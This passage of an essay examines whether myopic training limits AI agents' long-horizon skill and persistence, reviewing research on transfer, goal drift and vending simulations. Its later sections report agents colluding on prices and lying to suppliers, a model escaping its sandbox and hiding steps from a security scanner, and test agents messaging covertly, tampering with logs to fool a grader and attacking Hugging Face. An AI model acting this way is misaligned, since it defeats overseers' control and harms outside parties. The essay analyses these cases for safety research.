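To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further when the researchers put wrong answers into the history, and the more errors they added, the further it fell. They call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. Very large models lost almost no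 accuracy from length alone, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Prompting ordinary models to reason in writing before they answered didn't prevent self-conditioning, but the thinking versions of Qwen3, which had learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, didn't show it. At turn 100, they were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the models' old reasoning, so earlier turns influence them less. Removing earlier turns also helped the non-thinking models. That works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest figure, but a shop agent without its history would have no record of why it had dropped a supplier.

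The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99 percent accuracy per step. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. A long sum can also be split up and added in any order, which makes it easier than a job where each step depends on the last.

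### When short trips guarantee long ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) prove in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, an agent that is good at short tasks must also be good at long ones. Their proof covers tasks in which the agent has to get from one state to another, such as walking across a town.

Their proof uses a distance d(s, g) from a state s to a goal g. The distance may differ between the two directions, since walking uphill takes longer than walking down, but a detour can never be shorter than the direct route:

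d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Here w is a waypoint, an intermediate state. A policy is planning-invariant if it chooses the same action whether its target is the final goal or a waypoint on the best route there:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

A walker with this property sets off in the same direction whether someone tells her to go to the station or to the bridge on the way to it. Splitting her journey into stages wouldn't help her, because she would take the same route either way.

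Myers and colleagues prove that a policy that always takes the action leaving the shortest remaining distance can be planning-invariant. They also prove that if such a policy is optimal for every pair of states less than some distance c apart, it is optimal for every pair, however far apart.

The second proof works by doubling. Suppose the policy is optimal up to distance c, and the goal is nearly 2c away. A waypoint halfway along the best route is within c, so the policy's action towards the waypoint is optimal. Planning invariance means the policy takes the same action towards the goal. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the policy is optimal up to 2c, then 4c, and so on. If c is ten minutes, sixteen doublings extend it to about 455 days.

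This rules out the strongest form of the first reply, that an agent must always practise on distant goals to learn to reach them.

However, the result requires the agent to be optimal on every short trip, which is more demanding than being good at them. It covers new combinations of a familiar start and a familiar goal, and Myers and colleagues say that states the agent has never seen are beyond the scope of their work. A shop agent trained on ordinary mornings has never dealt with an empty bank account and three unpaid suppliers, but it might end up in that situation over a year.

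Developers could get closer to meeting the condition by starting ten-minute episodes in unusual situations, such as the middle of a recession. Short episodes would then cover many of the states that the argument from rare shocks assumed they would miss. The agent would still need to know which states lead to a profitable year. The instruction "maximise profit" doesn't specify a target state, so the agent would have to work out for itself what state to aim for by December.

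### Longer puzzles with the same rules

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested whether language models can carry skill from short tasks over to long ones. They built tasks that had the same rules and kind of reasoning and differed only in how many actions they needed. Longer versions made training unstable. The agents had more chances to go wrong, and credit assignment was harder.

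The researchers then shortened the tasks from the agent's point of view by letting it combine several moves into one action and by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. On Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, both changes made training more stable and improved performance. Models trained with shorter horizons also did better on versions of the tasks that were longer than any they had trained on.

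WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an online summary of the study, reports that models trained on Sudoku grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve grids with 45, but that they had trouble when a puzzle needed a solving technique missing from their training.

This is some of the best evidence that skill carries over from short tasks to long ones, but the increase from 30 cells to 45 is small compared with the one a shop agent would have to make, from ten minutes to a year. The Sudoku rules also stay the same however many cells are empty, whereas running the shop may require new techniques as the year goes on.

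The two ways of shortening a task affect safety differently. When an agent bundles moves, such as by filling three cells in one action, its training horizon covers fewer actions, but each action does more. This leaves more room for cheating within a single action, which MONA doesn't prevent. Subgoals are closer to what supporters of myopic training want, as long as rewards from later subgoals don't count towards earlier actions.

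The benefit Kim and colleagues got from subgoals also suggests that these agents were not planning-invariant, since a planning-invariant agent would do no better with its goal divided up.

### Chains of school problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer when they trained a small language model on school maths. They made long problems by joining short ones, using the answer to each as a number in the next.

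In one example, each problem uses the answer to the one before. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much, or $100. She has half the money, and gifts of $15 and $30 leave her $5 short. James writes a five-page letter, one page for each dollar Betty is short, to each of two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year. A mistake about Weng's pay would make both later answers wrong.

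The table gives the percentage of chains the model solved after each type of training. The last row is for a curriculum that began with single problems and worked up to chains of five.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
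| Chains of gradually increasing length | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

If only accuracy on single problems mattered, the original model should have solved about 69 percent of the pairs, since 0.828² is 0.69. It solved 35 percent. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor to the compounding formula:

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1)

Here s_j is the chance that everything is right up to problem j, and p is the accuracy on a single problem. The new factor σ_j is how reliably the model does whatever else a chain of that length requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers.

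Putting the results for pairs into this equation gives a σ_2 of about 0.51 for the original model, 0.49 after training on single problems, and 0.79 after the curriculum. Training on single problems made the model better at solving them but no better at joining them.

The model had only about 3 billion weights, and larger models may already chain problems well. Chaining can also produce unrealistic numbers, such as a letter of 117 pages, so part of the drop may come from the unusual arithmetic.

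The curriculum drew all its material from short problems but trained the model over a long horizon, so its success doesn't show that myopic training works. The researchers rewarded only the final answer of each chain, so the result of the fifth problem affected the update for the model's work on the first. *R-Horizon* (2025) also trains over a long horizon, applying reinforcement learning to dependent chains of single problems. Even the most advanced reasoning models it tested did considerably worse on long chains. The row for single problems is better evidence of what short training achieves, and it shows almost no transfer.

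Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for not starting with long chains. In their simplified model, rewards for long chains are so rare at first that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the chain's length. With a curriculum, it grows only in proportion to the length. Rewarding every correct link brings the same improvement, but in their calculation each link still gets credit for the rewards of later links, so that method isn't myopic either.

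### A small model that lost its way among tables

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why an agent that has mastered a short task fails at a longer one. The agents worked through chains of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables of data, such as sorting rows or removing a column. At each step, the agent saw every table produced so far and two possible next operations. It had to pick the right operation and write the command.

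The researchers trained some agents by showing them the correct action at each step, then let them work alone on 20 new tasks of each length. In the last column, the agent saw the contents of only the tables that the next operation needed.

| Model and training | 4 actions | 8 actions | 16 actions | 16 actions, relevant tables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained on this work | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | not given |
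| 1.7B, trained on 4 actions | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| 1.7B, trained on the length tested | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 | not given |
| 8B, untrained on this work | not given | 1/20 | 0/20 | 16/20 |
| 27B, untrained on this work | not given | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |

The last column shows that the small model in the second row had learned the operations but couldn't apply them when it saw all the tables at once, so the row isn't clear evidence of a failure of transfer. To check that earlier mistakes weren't to blame, the researchers also placed the model at points in the longer tasks where everything so far was correct. After the fourth action of a 16-action task, it chose correctly about 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance with two options. When it saw only the relevant tables, it was right 98 percent of the time.

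Prompt length doesn't seem to explain this. In another test, the researchers added eight irrelevant tables to 8-action tasks, which made the prompt more than four times as long. The agent's success rate fell only from 8 in 20 to 7 in 20.

Showing only the relevant tables also gives the agent a hint, because someone has already decided what is relevant. When the researchers named the relevant tables but left everything visible, the small model completed 7 of 20 tasks. With the same hint and only those tables visible, it completed 19. With a simpler filter that showed the two newest tables, without using the right answer, it completed none of them. Better software can therefore make up for short training if it can select the relevant information. A shop agent working in June might need one email from February out of several thousand, and finding it could be the hardest part of the job.

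The untrained 27B model did well for a different reason. The software rejected bad calls without damaging the tables, so the model could try again. It made at least one invalid call in every 16-action run and averaged nearly 23 calls per run. After the fourth action, when its work so far was correct, it chose the right next action 82 percent of the time. If every mistake had been fatal, as the compounding formula's second assumption has it, that accuracy would have taken the model through the last twelve actions in only about 9 percent of runs, but it finished 80 percent. Other settings may not offer this protection, since a supplier, for example, may fill a mistaken order instead of rejecting it.

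The third row matters most for the safeguard. The researchers trained agents on 16-action tasks by giving the correct answer for each action separately. No credit passed from later steps to earlier ones, which is as myopic as training can be. The small model still completed 17 of 20 long tasks, and the larger models completed all of theirs. So a short training horizon didn't prevent the agents from learning longer tasks, provided someone knew the right action at each step, although the small model did fail when its training tasks were short.

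A weakness in the first reply is that it tends to treat a short training horizon and practice on short tasks as the same thing. Developers could keep the training horizon at a single step, as MONA does, and still give an agent plenty of practice inside long projects. Nie and colleagues note that their method doesn't test whether an agent could find the right actions by itself or work out which ones caused a later result. An agent running the shop for a year would have to do both, because nobody has a list of the right actions to give it.

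### When longer training doesn't help

Nie and colleagues also trained the 27B model in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory with simple science tasks. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at new short tasks but only 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

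A model trained on a mixture of short and long tasks matched the correct next action more often (82 percent of the time instead of 70) but completed fewer tasks (27 of 90 attempts instead of 46). Choosing an agent by single-step accuracy alone would therefore have favored the worse one.

The length of training examples can also change how long an agent keeps trying. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on recordings of command-line work of different lengths. Those trained on the shortest recordings gave up too soon. Those trained on the longest were the most persistent after setbacks, which helped on tasks that required recovery, but they also kept changing work that was already good enough. In one failure, the agent wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting fault and broke the program while correcting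 it. On one task, the "16K" agent, trained on longer recordings than the "8K" agent, succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, against 5 of 8 for the "8K" agent, and took nearly twice as many rounds.

The pattern gives some support to the motivation version of the first reply, which holds that an agent without long-horizon training may lack the drive to push through obstacles, but eight attempts are too few to settle much. The pattern also concerns persistence at ordinary computer work, so it is not direct evidence about whether an agent would resist its owner.

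### How little long-horizon training is enough

All these language models were trained on huge amounts of text before the experiments, so they may already have learned something about long tasks. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by controlling what their models learned from the start. The researchers, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built toy worlds of alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. In these worlds, an agent makes items by following recipes, many of which need items that it must make first.

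Models that had learned only the individual steps struggled to combine them into long plans. A small amount of long-horizon data improved their planning substantially. Models also did better when they wrote out how each action would change the world before choosing one. Examples containing poor decisions hurt performance a lot, because the errors built up over a long task.

The first finding supports the claim that short practice isn't enough. The second makes the safeguard harder to apply, because withholding most long-horizon data achieves little if a small amount is enough. The histories and memoirs in a model's early training might supply that amount, although this experiment used complete recorded runs.

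Men and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with distillation as ways to improve a model after this first stage. In distillation, a student model attempts the task and a teacher model gives its own preferences for each small piece of text the student writes. With an ideal teacher, distillation worked on longer tasks and with worse early data than reinforcement learning did. When the teacher used procedures the student had never seen, the student could lose some of what it had already learned without properly learning the new method.

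In one common form of distillation, each update brings the student's next choice closer to the teacher's, without giving that choice credit for what happens later. A student trained this way could still acquire far-sighted habits from its teacher. If a company trained one model on year-long results and used it to teach a second model in this way, the second model's training horizon would be nominally short, but its skill would still come from long-horizon training.

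### Looking ahead after training

An agent's weakness at long tasks may also come from how it chooses actions after training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is greedy, because the agent scores each possible next action by how good it looks now and takes the one with the highest score.

They prove that choosing greedily can go arbitrarily badly. Suppose the shop agent can spend the morning on a flash sale, which it scores 8 out of 10, or on a visit to a new supplier, which it scores 3. A greedy agent runs the sale. But for any profit M, however large, one can construct a situation in which the sale leads to nothing and the visit leads to M. Keeping several promising plans open doesn't solve the problem if the agent ranks them by the same scores, since it may discard the best plan after the first step.

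In some of these situations, an agent can find the best plan by looking only one step ahead. The proofs assume nothing about how well the scores reflect the future. If the scores already included all later consequences, as the optimal Q-function in Ngo's objection to MONA does, a greedy agent would find the best plan.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts. They set traps by including first links that looked attractive but led nowhere useful. Greedy agents often took them and rarely recovered. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced agents to start with the right link, and all failed when agents were forced into the trap. Agents that simulated several steps before choosing avoided most traps. A model with 8 billion parameters, using a planning method built on this principle, often beat GPT-4o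 when GPT-4o used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Wang and colleagues added foresight with search software, without training the model on longer tasks. A customer could do the same to a myopically trained agent, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the training horizon as a safeguard. But the method depended on the agent knowing exactly where each link led and being able to get a score for the result. An agent running a shop would have to guess how customers will respond to a price rise, and looking further ahead with a bad model of customers mostly produces longer chains of wrong guesses.

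### Dividing a long job into short ones

Developers can also avoid the question of transfer by never giving the agent a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that took this approach to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER solved the 20-disk version, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

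The system used several separate runs of a language model for each move, so no run had to work out more than one step. It counted each run's answer as a vote and added runs until one answer led by a set number of votes. It also threw out responses that showed signs of being unreliable.

The voting is what makes the numbers work. At 99 percent accuracy and with no votes, an agent would have practically no chance of a million correct moves in a row. Suppose instead that the votes are independent, that there is only one wrong answer to compete with the right one, and that the winner must lead by three. The chance of a wrong move is then

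1 / (1 + (0.99/0.01)³)

or about one in a million, which gives roughly a 34 percent chance of finishing without an error. With a lead of four votes, the chance rises to about 99 percent, at a cost of about four model calls per move.

Sinha and colleagues found that having models vote on the final result of a long calculation helped only a little. By then, many of the runs had already gone wrong. MAKER instead corrects each step before the next one depends on it.

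Like the imaginary program in the paperclip essay, MAKER completed a very long task that none of its parts could have completed alone. But its task, the Towers of Hanoi, has a known procedure that determines every move, and anyone can check whether a move is right. Voting helps with random errors, but it wouldn't help if every copy of a model believed, for the same bad reason, that sandals will sell in November.

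Splitting the shop's year into short jobs is harder because somebody has to choose the jobs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, traces the idea back to older forms of reinforcement learning, including one in which a manager program set subgoals for worker programs. Only the manager has to plan for the long term. If the owner chooses the jobs, she supplies the long-term judgement herself, much as Barak and Edelman recommend. If the agent chooses them, it needs that judgement, which its training may have failed to provide.

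This may not be much of an obstacle for well-defined jobs. The survey describes one study in which agents made a complete plan at the start and revised it only when necessary. They were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action, and used a third to a half as much text. The tasks involved looking up and processing data, so a plan made at the start was unlikely to go out of date.

Developers can also build subgoals into training. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rewards for reaching milestones helped raise a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on web tasks from 6.4 to 43 percent. A milestone brings the reward closer to the action that earned it, so developers can use a shorter training horizon. But someone has to judge which milestones lead to success. That judgment is usually easy to check for a web task and harder for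 a shop, where signing up 500 new customers by March might help the business or bankrupt it.

### Waiting for the consequences

The evidence suggests that skill transfers best when a longer task repeats the same kind of step more times. An agent that can fill 30 cells may fill 45, and a system that uses voting and a reliable procedure can take a million steps. Small models often fail even at such tasks, but larger models, a clearer presentation of the task and the chance to retry all help. Withholding long tasks from training is therefore unlikely to keep a capable agent from doing long, repetitive and easily checked work.

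The shop owner's goal is long in a different way from the tasks in these experiments, where each step was right or wrong when the agent took it, even if nobody rewarded it until later. Whether it was right to order 200 pairs of boots in August may depend on the weather in December. This makes it hard to state the agent's accuracy per step, which the compounding formula requires as an input. Retrying is also less useful when a mistake takes four months to appear.

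None of these studies trained an agent only on short-term results and then measured how it handled uncertain consequences months later. The tasks they used were very different. Sixteen operations on a table can take a few minutes, and even the million moves of the Towers of Hanoi have no uncertain outcomes.

A simulated shop could test the missing case fairly directly. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same simulated days, counting rewards for ten minutes after each action in the first copy, a day in the second and three months in the third. They could start some episodes in the middle of a slump, so that the agents with short horizons also had experience of bad times. Then they could run each agent for many simulated years and see how much cash it kept in reserve before anything went wrong. If the ten-minute agent saved as prudently as the three-month agent, the first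 reply would be much weaker. If it spent its cash in good months and went bankrupt in the first slump, a short training horizon would still limit what users could get from their agents, at least until someone gave them a better planner.

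## What agents do when told to pursue a long-term goal

An agent that can run a shop for a year might still not try very hard. The argument against myopic training holds only if the agent also adopts the owner's goal, pursues it for months, and treats obstacles as problems to solve. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in simulated companies, and in 2026 OpenAI found some of it in its own computer systems.

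### How much the wording matters

In 2024 Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran some of the best-known early tests, in which they gave leading models a strongly worded goal in the prompt. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) summarises these tests as showing that the models could covertly pursue goals that conflicted with what people wanted from them, and could hide their real abilities and aims. The models behaved rather like schemers, although their goal came from the prompt.

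The argument predicts roughly this. But showing that a model can do something doesn't show how often it would do it in response to an ordinary request, and few customers word their requests so strongly.

Arike and colleagues measured how much difference the wording makes. They put four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each model a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the fund's companies. The main test lasted 30 steps of one quarter each, or seven and a half simulated years. Along the way, the researchers sent the model news stories about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all favouring the other goal, but never directly told it to change its goal.

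They then calculated a score for goal drift, which is the tendency to move away from the original goal over time:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the model put into suitable stocks without pressure to do otherwise, and φ_e is the share under that pressure. If the share fell from 80 percent to 60 percent, the drift would be 0.2. If the share rose, the drift would be zero.

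When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, average drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across models. A model at 0.93 had almost completely stopped doing what the prompt asked. When the goal was low emissions, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The models therefore drifted most from profit, the goal closest to the shop owner's.

In another version, the researchers told each model that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely. This reduced drift significantly for every model, and a similar addition for the emissions goal also reduced drift. In the hardest setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

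A separate test gave the model a temporary goal, such as maximising profit until the fund was worth $5 billion, after which it had to return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues found signs that, as the text got longer, the models became more likely to copy the pattern of their earlier actions, much as the models in the adding experiments copied their earlier mistakes. After many quarters of buying oil stocks, for example, the most likely continuation is to buy more. This is different from a known worry about advanced AI that the drift slightly resembles, in which a system starts making money as a means to something else and ends up pursuing it for its own sake.

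### Newer models hold on longer

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, asking them to pursue profit and applying pressure for 30 steps. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, still did. The prompt was even more explicit than the strong version from 2025, so these results can't be compared fairly with the drift of 0.93. But GPT-4o-mini drifted with the same prompt, so the wording can't fully explain why the newer models drifted less.

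The newer models lost some of this steadiness when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its mistakes. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. A shop owner who replaced her agent and gave the new one all the old one's records might therefore pass on its bad habits too. The effect seems to depend on the setting, since Menon and colleagues got different results in a simulated emergency room.

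Another of their experiments counts against the third reply to the argument, that an agent has no reason to keep pursuing a goal once its owner replaces it. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude also did well.

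The researchers didn't send a message announcing the change, so some models may have missed it. The models' behavior also fits habit better than attachment to profit. Still, an owner who wants her agent to drop a goal would be wise to start a new session and make the change obvious.

Who gives the instruction also matters. When the system prompt asked for profit and the next message from the user asked for low emissions, the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and the ordinary version of Claude usually followed the user. If the shop agent ran on a model that usually follows the user, the owner's order could often override limits that the company supplying the agent had put in the system prompt.

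Menon and colleagues point out that goal drift has offered some protection, because an agent that can't keep to a goal for long also can't deceive anyone for long to pursue it. Agents that resist drift don't have this limitation and may be harder to correct. The steadiness that makes an agent useful for a year's work therefore also strengthens the argument against myopic training.

### A year in charge of a vending machine

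The fund managers mostly had to choose between two kinds of stock. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is closer to running a shop. The agent has to find suppliers, order products, stock a simulated vending machine and pay fees.

Early models could do this well in one run and fail badly in another. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered sensibly from suppliers. In its shortest run, it couldn't work out how to stock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent increasingly alarmed emails to imaginary executives, and announced, less than a quarter of the way through the run, that the business had closed. The simulation continued, and the model sent an emergency complaint about "unauthorized fees".

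When it met a practical difficulty, this agent abandoned the goal instead of scheming to stay in business. This is roughly what one would expect from the capability version of the first reply.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made it harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now has to run its business for a simulated year, deal with hostile suppliers and other disruptions, and process many millions of tokens. Each model's main score is its average over five runs. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. The models available when it published that figure, including Gemini 3 Pro, made much less.

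Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test from the summer of 2026 in which three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under false names. When they learned they would be competing on the same busy street, they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the $63,000, which assumes no such competition.

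These agents stayed in business for the year, and some of their misconduct makes sense as a way to earn more. Agreeing on a minimum price protects every seller's profit, and a seller that then undercuts it attracts customers while the others keep to the agreement. A shop owner could face legal trouble if her agent made such an agreement with the shoe shop across the road.

The instruction to make money doesn't seem to be enough to cause such behaviour, though. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 won an earlier competition with clean tactics, while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, so this is weak evidence. But if he was right, the difference would come from the models themselves, including how their developers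 trained them, because both had the same goal.

Even recent agents can pursue a business goal for a long time without being very good at it. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse. Stock in the warehouse earns nothing until somebody puts it in a machine, and each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based inventory program, so a shop owner might reasonably worry about an agent's ordering as well as its honesty.

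### Agents trained on longer examples

Unlike these tests, the October 2026 study of command-line agents, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied how the agents were trained. It is the closest we have to direct evidence that the length of training shapes an agent's disposition as well as its skill.

The researchers trained four copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same set of about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model working at a command line. They cut the recordings off after roughly 4,000 tokens for one copy, and after roughly 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 for the others. The shortest versions showed how jobs begin but often not how the stronger model recovered when something went wrong later. Each of the four resulting agents then made eight attempts at every task in a standard test.

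| Recordings cut off at | Successful attempts, all tasks | Repaired an old Fortran program | Built a working web scraper | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 78 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 10 hours |
| 8K tokens | 97 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 22 hours |
| 12K tokens | 111 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 35 hours |
| 16K tokens | 110 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 51 hours |

In the Fortran task, the program always fails to build at first, and the agent has to find out why. The web scraper, a program that collects information from web pages, contained a bug that agents could avoid or repair. The 4K agent never recovered after seeing the bug. Sometimes it decided that the faulty behaviour was acceptable, or corrected a report instead of the bad data behind it. Four of the 16K agent's five successes came after the bug had appeared, including one that took 22 rounds.

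The 16K agent's tendency to carry on too long also shows in the averages. Its successful runs took 12.7 rounds, compared with 10.8 for the 12K agent, but its overall success rate was no higher.

All four agents learned by imitation, with no credit for later results, so all four had a training horizon of a single step. The length of the training horizon therefore can't explain why some gave up and others persisted. The agents differed in how far into a job their examples went and in how much text they trained on.

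This result counts against the safeguard, because an agent can apparently learn to persist from enough examples of others persisting, even if it is never rewarded for a distant result. Developers who wanted an agent that gave up easily would also have to limit those examples.

Skill may explain part of the change. On the Fortran task, the 16K agent used fewer rounds per run than the 8K agent (12.9 versus 15.5), so its extra successes came from better repairs and not just more attempts. It is also hard to tell whether an agent fails to recover because it doesn't know how or because it doesn't care to. The researchers treat differences of one or two successes on a task as noise.

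### A model that didn't stop at the sandbox

A change from giving up to carrying on also appears in a much more capable system. OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked. The new model often looked for a way around those limits.

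In one case, the model's goal was to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, as part of a public competition. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But under the competition's instructions, entrants were to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results.

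The goal explains less of this behavior than one might think, because an agent can try to get around a barrier without having a far-reaching aim. The model found two conflicting instructions about where to post its result, chose the wrong one, and carried it out very persistently. The result was already good, and publishing it did nothing to improve it, and the model wasn't trying to collect resources when it gained access to the internet.

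In a second case, the goal explains much more of the model's behaviour. A user asked the model to solve a problem, and it noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, which it tried to obtain. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised part of what it was doing so that the scanner wouldn't detect it. But its comments openly described what it was doing and why, so it wasn't hiding this from the user, as a schemer presumably would have.

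OpenAI paused access to the model and worked on several remedies. The company's models had become worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training the new model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. So an agent may keep working on its task after forgetting the limits that came with it. The fund experiments measured whether agents forget their goal, but the shop owner could be worse off if her agent remembered to pursue profit and forgot the rule against borrowing.

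### Seven hundred agents with a test to pass

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Many agents therefore had an impossible task, and some had several days to spend on it.

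METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

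Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. They believed that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. So they spent much of their effort looking for ways to deceive the grader, including tampering with their own records. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

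The goal of passing the test explains much of this conduct. Stealing passwords, gaining access to other people's computers and controlling one's own records are the kind of subgoals instrumental convergence predicts. But no user had given these agents a far-reaching goal. Each had a single test to pass within one run, which fits Carlsmith's warning about long episodes.

Some agents acted against their own goals. Several risked failing their tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. Some of them believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing by seeing a flag, so they had little to lose. One with a large remaining budget hesitated. Others urged it to go ahead, and it reasoned that its own chance of passing might already be close to zero. Another agent removed a device it had set up to gather information about the grader, because the device might have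 made it fail.

Of 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. According to METR, the agents did so although they recognised it was outside their task. They thought research into cheating would be widely useful, and they tended to help their peers. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, though METR didn't investigate whether this was the cause.

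This suggests that an agent could also acquire a goal after training from another AI system. Even if the shop owner writes a careful prompt, her agent will also read messages from suppliers' and customers' agents, and it could take on goals from those messages if it tends to accept assignments from other AI systems.

METR's investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and tended to favor the agents it was reading about. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than the account of what they did.

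### What an experiment would have to separate

The public evidence doesn't show whether long-horizon training caused this behaviour. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the model that escaped its sandbox was built for long tasks. But the companies that make such models combine text prediction, several kinds of reinforcement learning and safety training, and they publish few of the details. OpenAI removed some information about how it trained the research model from METR's report, and the investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning.

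Differences in skill also make persistence harder to interpret. OpenAI's earlier models tried less persistently to get out of the sandbox, but they also failed to find a way out. A newer model may try harder because it puts more weight on finishing the task, or because its attempts have succeeded more often.

Researchers could use the simulated shop proposed earlier to separate these explanations if they studied how the agents behave as well as how much money they make. The copies of one model, trained with horizons from ten minutes to three months, would all need the same safety training, and researchers could add a copy trained with MONA. They would train the copies until all of them did an ordinary day's work equally well, then give each the owner's instruction to maximise profit over the next year.

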